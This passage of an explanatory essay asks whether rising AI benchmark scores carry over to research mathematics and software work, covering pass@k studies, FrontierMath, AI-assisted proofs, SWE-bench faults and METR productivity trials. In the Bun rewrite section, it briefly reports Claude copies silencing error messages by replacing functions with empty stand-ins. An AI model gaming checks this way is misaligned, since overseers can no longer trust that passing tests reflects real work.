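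A model that does well on ARC-AGI-3 can still do much worse on other kinds of puzzle. It receives each ARC-AGI-3 game as a grid of numbers, so it can master the game without being good at interpreting images. Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test from Scale Labs, which runs public rankings of AI models, measures intuitive visual reasoning about images and videos. Gemini 4 Argon scores 55.4 percent on it and GPT-6 Astra scores 53.6 percent. Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so the two are effectively tied. Moravec's paradox suggests that people would do better than models on a visual test, but the models' scores alone can't confirm that.

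In March, ARC-AGI-3 was a new test that people could solve and models failed. Designers look for tasks that current models fail, so such a test shows only that the models still have some weakness. It would be more informative to know how many kinds of task the designers tried and how many of them the models failed, but benchmark designers seldom report this. If models failed at eight of ten kinds of everyday task, their weaknesses would be common, whereas failing at two of a thousand would mean they were close to matching people on tasks of that length and format.

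Such tests would have run out if determined designers, free to use pictures, video, sound and long games, could no longer find anything that untrained people do easily on the first attempt and the best models don't. A single saturated benchmark can't show this. Even then, the result would cover only tasks short enough for a volunteer to finish in a test session, which leaves out most jobs. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but its definition covers only intellectual tasks on a computer and excludes most actual jobs.

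ARC-AGI-4 may be an early sign that puzzles people can solve easily but models can't are becoming harder to find. Faisal reports that it will test invention, meaning tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Many people find that difficult too. If most people fail the test, a model's failure won't show that it lacks an ability ordinary people have.

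## Mathematics, from checkable answers to new theorems

ARC Prize wants its next test to measure invention. Mathematicians can already test something close to that by giving a model a question nobody has answered, and since the spring of 2026 language models have answered several. In mid-2024, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for them, according to *FrontierMath*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. This is the strongest case for inferring from rising scores that language models will overtake humans.

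The rise followed a change in what developers train models to do. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) call reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers the key driver of recent progress in mathematics and programming. However, they doubt that it gives models fundamentally new abilities.

### Training on answers that a program can check

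Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it was correct. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards it for being right. Developers collect problems with answers that a program can check, such as competition problems whose answer is a number, and repeat these steps many times:

1. The model writes several solutions to one problem, each with its reasoning and a final answer. The solutions differ because the software picks tokens partly at random.
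2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each solution.
4. Training makes the tokens in above-average solutions a little more likely and those in below-average solutions a little less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are right. Subtracting the average reward of 0.25 leaves each right solution with +0.75 and each wrong one with −0.25. (Developers usually rescale these numbers, which doesn't change their signs.) If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every solution gets zero, so the model learns only from problems that it solves in some attempts but not all.

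The program checks only the final answer, so a solution with two errors that cancel out earns the full reward, while one that is correct until a slip in the last line earns nothing. But the model can earn rewards for methods that no person has used, as AlphaZero did, and many researchers expected language models to discover new methods the same way.

### One attempt or a hundred

Yue's team tested that expectation by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, *pass@k*, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If a model has the same probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then

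pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that has a 5 percent chance of solving each problem on any attempt will solve about 5 percent of the problems with one attempt each, and about 99 percent (1 − 0.95^100) with 100 attempts each. The table compares it with a second model, which has an 80 percent chance per attempt of solving 60 percent of the problems and no chance of solving the rest.

| Attempts per problem | 5% chance on every problem | 80% chance on 60% of problems |
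|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

The second model is better for someone who needs a single answer, while the first is better for someone who can reliably check answers and pay for a hundred attempts.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this contrast when they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, which had only been pretrained, with versions that had also gone through reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-trained versions did better with one attempt, but on every mathematics benchmark the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts at each problem on the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its reinforcement-trained version. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1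 to 42.5 percent, while the share that the model could solve within 256 attempts fell.

The researchers concluded that training had made solutions the base model could already produce more likely, and some rarer ones less likely. Lowering the temperature had a similar effect on the Lichess models, which played better by choosing the most likely move. But less varied output can't be the whole explanation, because the trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts when the researchers raised its temperature to make its output equally varied.

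Luck could also explain some of the base models' success. Answers to the AIME, an American competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 64 percent chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. Yue's team therefore read the solutions to the AIME problems that the base model seldom got right. Leaving out one unclear case, they found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by guessing is nearly impossible.

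Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that such training runs had been too short. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of tasks, including logic puzzles. It learned to solve some problems that the starting model had failed no matter how many attempts it got. It improved most on tasks where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, the range of problems it could solve didn't grow.

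*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees with *ProRL* in its title. A curriculum usually starts with easier problems and moves to harder ones, which helps because a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails.

These findings are compatible. A short training run on problems near the base model's level may mostly sharpen abilities the model already has, while a longer or better-ordered run may add new ones. Yue's team had left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake its base model. Outsiders can't settle the question for the strongest models, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base versions.

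The distinction may also matter less for long proofs. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 99 percent, it will complete the proof more than once in three attempts. By the strict standard, the model has gained nothing, since it could already do every step and would eventually have produced the whole proof, but only after the training would a mathematician find it useful.

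### FrontierMath before and after its correction

FrontierMath is a collection of problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, with answers a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, had 50 research-level problems when Epoch launched it in July 2025, and the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

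The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a second version, which addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. A model that solves a problem correctly loses the point if the answer key is wrong, so nobody could have honestly scored close to 100 percent on the old version.

Errors in the problems may also have made the launch score too low, but that can't explain much of the rise. If errors were about as common in Tier 4 as in the rest of the collection, about 58 percent of its problems were sound. The best model at launch scored 5 percent overall, so it solved fewer than one in ten of the sound problems.

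FrontierMath still resembles the models' training, because each problem has a precise question and an answer that its writer already knows. Testing whether the improvement carried over to research requires questions whose answers nobody knew.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Announcements that AI has solved an open problem can mislead. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician famous for the questions he posed. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public database of these problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". The model had found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Weil deleted the post.

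Even a real solution is little evidence of how often models succeed, since companies seldom report the problems their models failed to solve. Bloom and Tom Adamczewski, a researcher at Epoch, designed a benchmark to record the failures too. Bloom picked 68 conjectures from 652 open problems in his database (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). He chose the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting, and included only those whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

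Such problems have no answer key, so the models had to write their proofs in *Lean*, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of a Lean proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. A model could succeed by proving or disproving a conjecture. It had one attempt, $300 of computing and 72 hours, with no internet access or human help.

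GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. The researchers then let Astra try again with larger budgets and different settings, and it settled three more:

| Erdős problem | Subject | Astra's result | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 |
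| 74 | Networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | Trees inside networks with many links | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Networks that avoid a given pattern | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The first of these, which Erdős posed in 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of n such numbers can't fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets where it was about 22 percent of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ, so the conjecture is false.

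The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. Astra completed 172 attempts on 56 of the conjectures that stayed open, and none succeeded. Its results look more like those of the second model in the pass@k table than the first, because it solved a few problems quite reliably and most not at all, at least with up to five attempts each.

The benchmark may underestimate the models. A model can find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, especially if Lean's library lacks a standard theorem the argument needs. The benchmark also gives no credit for partial results. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another project, First Proof, that avoids the translation by having expert referees grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. Its ten problems came from mathematicians who had already found short proofs and kept them private. On seven of the ten, at least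 one of four AI systems produced a proof that passed. Models evidently do far better on problems of the size that mathematicians meet in their ordinary work than on famous ones.

Solving two of the 68 is still remarkable, because people had been unable to solve these problems. Bloom, who had objected to the October 2025 claim, describes AI solutions to three other well-known Erdős problems as a watershed in AI's ability to do meaningful mathematical research. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved one of the three, the unit distance conjecture, which dates from 1946 and concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.

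On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. It warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, and a proof in ordinary language still needs a human referee. Three weeks later, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by anyone, many of them through this release, so the model had solved at most a quarter. Bloom had chosen the problems before OpenAI published, so this gives a rough success rate on problems that OpenAI didn't pick. Nobody outside the company knows how much computing the model used, so the rate isn't comparable with Astra's 2 out of 68.

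### A counterexample anyone can check

The easiest AI result to verify came in July 2026 and concerns the Jacobian conjecture. The German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller stated it in its general form in 1939, as SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* explains. It is about polynomial formulas that move the points of a space. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a formula stretches or shrinks the space near each point. Keller conjectured that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial formula will always move every point back to where it was.

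Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, gave the problem to Claude Fable 5, and the model found this formula for moving a point (x, y, z):

```
new x = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
new y = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
new z = 2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, so according to the conjecture it should be reversible. But it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1), (1/2, −3, 26) and (−1/2, 3, 26), to (−1, 0, 0), so it cannot be reversed. Readers can check this by hand. NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026) reports that Terence Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman also checked it. The original two-dimensional version of the conjecture remains open.

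Some mathematicians were less impressed. Andrew Blumberg said the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing", as The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* reports. He argued that machines can search through the great many polynomials more easily than people can. A counterexample settles a question but may not explain the answer. This objection is weaker against a long proof, which a search through formulas wouldn't find.

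### Fluids and particles

The Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each solution. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Nobody knew whether speeds in an initially smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time.

OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that an unreleased system had solved the Navier-Stokes problem. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, some 10,000 copies of the model worked on it for 88 hours and sent one another 2.7 million messages. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean.

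People strongly influenced the choice of problem. OpenAI began a week earlier, after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved something related. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone had expected this Millennium Problem to be the next one solved.

NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported two weeks after the announcement that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned little from it. Their belief is weaker confirmation than a published check of the Lean code. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a separate paper claiming that a fluid can break down without any outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported at the time that nobody outside their team had checked it.

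In October, OpenAI next claimed that a model had solved half of another Millennium Problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four known forces. The problem asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and a proof that it predicts no massless particles, and OpenAI said the model had done the first part. On 10 November, five outside physicists convened by OpenAI confirmed that the Lean code proved the right statement. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version.

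The proof builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, thinks that ten mathematicians like Balaban could have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the model did an enormous amount of skilled work on an existing plan. Witten knows of no such plan for the second part of the problem and guesses that its solution is still far off.

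### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have had a good formula for estimating how many there are below any given number since the 19th century. The real count wanders above and below the estimate. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann connected the size of this error to a function now named after him, the Riemann zeta function. For any s greater than 1, it is

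ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which they can picture as points on a plane. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis is that all these other points lie on a single vertical line, where the real part of s is 1/2. If so, the primes stay as close to the estimate as possible.

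On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean. In an accompanying note, he said he had chosen the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps and "far outpaced me", he is quoted as saying in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. He admitted that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the collaboration took about six weeks.

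Nobody can read 17 million lines, so confidence in the proof depends on the checking. The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems, published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) a day later. They addressed the main ways in which such a proof could fail. One checking program might miss a false step, so they ran several independent programs on the proof. The proof might also establish an easier statement that only resembles the hypothesis, so they used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was identical to the statement already in Mathlib, which specialists had examined.

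According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the number theorist Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that all 175,187 files pass and that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The proof also covers a generalised hypothesis for the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions, but not for every function to which mathematicians have extended Riemann's idea.

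The Clay Institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it couldn't have awarded the prize by December. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era" and that the institute hadn't decided whether Alpöge could receive it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

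Anthropic sells Claude and listed its shares on the stock market in the same week, which is a reason to be suspicious of any claim it makes. Anyone with enough computing power can check the proof without trusting the company. But the account of who contributed what does require trust, because it comes from Alpöge, an employee. By his account, Claude did mathematics that a first-rate specialist couldn't do and couldn't immediately follow, though the specialist chose the problem and the route.

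Step 2 of the inference holds up much better in mathematics than it did for language tests. Models that improved on problems with known answers also became able to prove results that nobody had proved before. Step 3 is harder to judge, because a conjecture is about as well specified as a task can be.

### Choosing questions and building theories

Riemann showed that a question about primes could become a question about the zeros of a function. He never proved his hypothesis about those zeros, but it has given other mathematicians something to work on for 167 years. Much of the work mathematicians value consists of finding questions worth asking, and definitions and theories that make many separate problems easier to understand.

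The mathematician Daniel Litt says that in his own research, discovering what the crucial intermediate results should state is often much harder than proving them. Adamczewski and Bloom cite him to explain why their benchmark covers only part of research. They add that even if a system settled all 68 conjectures, people would still have to understand the solutions and the ideas in them. Understanding them would already be a large job. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the proof needed serious rewriting before it could teach people much. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement of principles by mathematicians, says that proofs should provide understanding as well as certainty.

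Litt's observation is less reassuring for mathematicians than it may seem. A model can't write a long proof without deciding which intermediate results to aim for, so the systems that produced these proofs must already do some of what he finds hardest. But they had a fixed target, and an intermediate result is useful if it helps to reach that target. Mathematicians have no such test for whether a new question is worth a decade of work, and they usually find out only by doing the work.

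Developers could try to train this judgment anyway. They could reward a model for definitions that shorten many known proofs, which a program can measure, or have mathematicians rate its questions, much as people rate chatbots' answers. A model trained the first way might only learn to compress existing mathematics, and one trained the second way might copy its raters' current taste. But human mathematicians also learn what matters partly from their teachers, and some develop better taste than their teachers had.

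Some people who study AI risk expect the remaining human advantage to disappear soon. The career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours reports that Ryan Greenblatt has moved towards expecting superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within one or two years. Buck Shlegeris, whose team once had people guess the next token, thinks there is about a one in three chance that AI companies will build it within a year. They changed their minds because of evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. In that field, tests of research judgment bear on the question more directly than any theorem does. A superintelligent system would presumably also choose mathematical questions better than people do.

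The same article notes that models' mathematics scores haven't risen much faster than before, even though models have begun to solve Millennium Problems. A forecaster watching only the scores would have underestimated what the models can now do. The scores also reveal little about the models' taste in problems, because people wrote every test question. A better sign of taste would be a question or definition that a model proposed on its own and that mathematicians then chose to spend years on. The famous results of 2026 all answered questions that people had asked.

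## Software, from passing tests to shipped products

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers has raised models' scores in programming as well as in mathematics. But code that passes its tests still has to fit into a larger product, satisfy its maintainers and reach someone who wants to use it, whereas a correct proof is enough to answer a mathematical question. Researchers have measured what happens at each of these stages, so software is a good field for checking how much of the improvement in test scores carries over to practical work.

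### How SWE-bench works

Programmers share code on GitHub, a website where users can report a fault or request a feature in a post called an *issue*. Someone who has written a solution submits it as a *pull request*, and the project's maintainers decide whether to *merge* it into the official code.

*SWE-bench* (2023) turned 2,294 of these issues, from 12 popular projects written in Python, into a benchmark. Programmers had already solved all of them, so the benchmark's designers could restore the code to its state before each fix and give a model the same issue to solve.

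The model gets the code and the text of the issue, and edits the code. A program then runs two sets of hidden tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. One set fails on the old code and should pass on the new code. The other set passed before and should still pass, to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if its code passes every test in both sets.

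In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the problems in SWE-bench, or about 45. Because some were unfair, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems in 2024 and published a selection of 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score on the selection was 80.9 percent. Even if the selection is easier, that can't explain the rise, because Claude 2 would have scored only 9 percent if all the problems it solved had been among the 500.

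### Tests that fail good code and pass bad code

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified that February, after auditing 138 of the 500 problems. These were the ones its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4 percent of the 138 had serious faults.

The share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is lower, because OpenAI audited problems that models often failed. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the 500, which is still more than Epoch AI's estimate of 5 to 10 percent. If those 82 were unsolvable, the highest score a model could get without cheating would be about 84 percent, so a model with 80.9 percent could gain only about 3 points.

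The most common fault was overly strict tests, which make scores too low. In one problem, the model has to make a diagram-drawing program use the type labels in Python code. The tests require a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a model could fix the problem correctly and still fail because it gave its function another name. In another problem, the original programmer had dealt with three issues at once, and the tests cover all three, but the model gets a description of only one.

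A test can also be too lenient. Suppose an issue asks for a calendar to handle leap years, and the tests cover only 2023 and 2024. A model that treats every fourth year as a leap year will pass, but its calendar will be wrong in 2100.

Contamination also raises scores, because companies train their models on public code. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a short hint about one problem, the model reproduced the original programmer's fix exactly. Another problem, from the web software Django, requires a setting called `edit_only` that its description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of Django had added this setting, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The model solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Overly strict tests can therefore favour models that have seen the answers and underestimate the ability of others.

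OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited it as well and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. A model that solved every sound task and no others would score about 70 percent, so the best model must have passed many broken ones. Lenient tests probably explain some of these passes. For 9.4 percent of the tasks, lenient tests were the fault that the reviewing engineers chose most often.

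OpenAI had a commercial reason to criticise SWE-bench Verified, since Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. But OpenAI published examples that anyone can check, and it later made similar criticisms of the benchmark it had recommended instead.

### What maintainers would merge

Even a test without these faults checks only what the code does. Maintainers also have to read the code and change it for years. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, therefore asked maintainers to judge code that had passed the tests.

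For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches, or proposed changes, by five models. The oldest model dated from mid-2024, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The tests had passed 265 of the patches. METR included the 31 that failed to find out whether the tests often rejected good work. Those 31 patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers would have accepted a failed patch on only one of them.

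As a control, the maintainers reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged years before. Nobody told them which patches came from people. They accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, so a rejection doesn't always mean a patch is bad. METR adjusted for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34 percent of the issues, its adjusted score is 50 percent.

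After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than on the benchmark.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem, and others broke code elsewhere in the project. Many worked but were badly written, for example too long or didn't follow the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 passed many more tests than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its patches, because much of the newly passing code was of poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. Judging by the benchmark alone would therefore date much of this progress one model too early.

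The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because each had only one attempt, while the human patches had already been revised after comments from maintainers. But the maintainers ignored their usual rule that a patch must include new tests, which helped the models. METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the faults, and doesn't claim that models can't write acceptable code.

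The researchers also found that acceptance was rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. The evidence for this is much weaker, and the difference wasn't statistically significant when they included only models that were the best at their release. The study gives good evidence of a gap for models up to late 2025, but it can't show whether the gap has since grown or closed.

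### Developers with and without AI

A patch that needs corrections can still save time. METR tested this in a randomised trial between February and June 2025, and METR (2026) describes both the trial and a later attempt to repeat it. Experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. Yet the developers thought AI had made them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). The slowdown surprised many experts, partly because the best models at the time could already solve 40 to 52 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

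This result is now mostly of historical interest. One participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that the models improved greatly in the months after the trial began. The participant found it plausible that AI had been a hindrance at first, but much less plausible that the later models were. The finding that developers can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time is still relevant. Companies often rely on such impressions when they report how much AI has helped.

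METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers took 18 percent less time and the new ones took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20.

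For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that take 10 hours each with or without AI, and ten more that AI shortens from 10 hours to 2. AI reduces the total from 200 hours to 120, a saving of 40 percent. If the developer submits only the first ten tasks, the trial will find no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Other developers ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task took. METR thinks AI was probably speeding these developers up by early 2026, but can't tell by how much. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analyst estimated a speedup of about 20 percent using assumptions that deliberately favoured AI.

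The developers' reluctance is some evidence that the tools had become useful, since they gave up paid work because of it. But people also give up income to make work more pleasant, and the developers in the first trial had liked a tool that slowed them down.

### More code, slightly more software

If AI speeds up programming, more software should eventually reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier, and measured the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

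The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types; supervised agents, which edit code while the programmer watches; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone and then submit a pull request. A *commit* is a saved set of related changes, and a *release* is a version of the software packaged for use.

| What developers produced | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Total compared with no AI |
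|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 percent in total and releases by only 30 percent. The comparison exaggerates the gap a little, because the figure for commits includes the effect of autonomous agents, which the researchers couldn't estimate for releases. Without those agents, commits rose by about 145 percent, still almost five times the rise in releases.

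The researchers couldn't assign tools at random, and people may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period. To see how much this mattered, they applied the same method to Docker, a popular non-AI programming tool. Its adopters made 23 percent more commits in the long run, so this kind of bias could explain only a small part of the increase. A more serious limitation is that the release figures cover only developers who had released something in the weeks before they adopted AI, which leaves out anyone who shipped a first product with AI's help.

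Those newcomers should appear in app stores. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps on four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found a broad increase from mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four, and a larger share of the apps had almost no users. The apps may be worse, or people may need longer to discover them. The data can't distinguish these explanations, and they exclude software that companies write for their own use.

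Trends that began before AI can also be mistaken for its effects. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) finds that Python packages created after ChatGPT's launch had 13 releases in their first year, compared with 6 for packages created in 2014. But the number had already reached 10 in 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed.

### The bottleneck

Demirer's team attributes the small rise in releases to a bottleneck. For example, a new feature might take ten hours, four to write the code and six to decide what to build, review the result and release it. A tool that writes code ten times as fast cuts the four hours to 0.4 and the total to 6.4, so the programmer can finish 56 percent more features in the same time. Even a tool that wrote the code instantly would leave six hours of work, so the gain could never exceed 67 percent.

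The researchers' own model has six stages, from lines of code to releases. If output at one stage becomes G times as large and people's work at the next stage stays the same, output there becomes

(0.75/G³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as large. They chose the constants to fit the results for autocomplete. If G is 10, the next stage gains about 59 percent, and making G infinite hardly changes this. After all five steps from lines of code to releases, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9 percent.

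This calculation assumes that the tool helps only with writing code. Agents already do more than that, and their effects on files, commits and pull requests were mostly larger than the formula predicts. Better models also helped. Among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the effect on commits rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. The bottleneck may therefore ease as models take over reviewing and other later stages.

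The low number of releases also doesn't by itself show what models can't do. People may still review the code because it contains too many mistakes, as the maintainers' verdicts suggest, or because their employers haven't changed their procedures yet. Only the first reason is evidence that humans are still better, and employers' delay in changing procedures could hide a model's superiority for years.

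### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

AI companies report much larger changes in their own work. Anthropic stated in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic sells a programming tool, but unlike a benchmark score, it counts code that the company accepted.

Independent estimates for other programmers are lower and slightly older. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a program trained to recognise AI-written Python in the work of 160,000 developers. It estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States, and that this had raised developers' output by 3.6 percent. So even if a model writes most of a company's code, the company doesn't necessarily produce several times as much software.

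The best evidence that models can do far more than write small patches is the rewriting of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Claude translated the program's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Zig programmers have to make sure memory is released at the right time, and mistakes had caused crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler catches many such mistakes before the program runs.

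Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files. Eventually about 64 copies of the model were working at once. Whenever one copy wrote code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. Sumner watched for problems and changed the instructions when he found them. At one stage, for example, the copies got rid of error messages by replacing functions with empty stand-ins.

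The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million individual checks, before Sumner merged it. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his estimate deserves some caution. The result is easier to confirm, because Claude Code has used the new version since June, which Willison (2026) checked on his own copy in July. Sumner also lists 19 new faults that the tests missed, all since fixed by his team. One came from a check that is written almost the same way in both languages. Zig always runs the code inside the check, but Rust leaves it out of the version built for users. That code was necessary, so a feature worked for Bun's programmers but failed for some users.

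Bun is an exception to the bottleneck. Sumner read a lot of the code but couldn't have read a million new lines closely, so he relied on the tests and on Claude's reviews of its own work. He could do this because the old program defined what the new one should do, and its tests could run on either version. Programmers have many jobs like this, such as moving a bank's old software to a new language, and models may soon do most of them. A team building a new product has no finished version to copy, and often learns what its tests should have checked only after customers start using the product.

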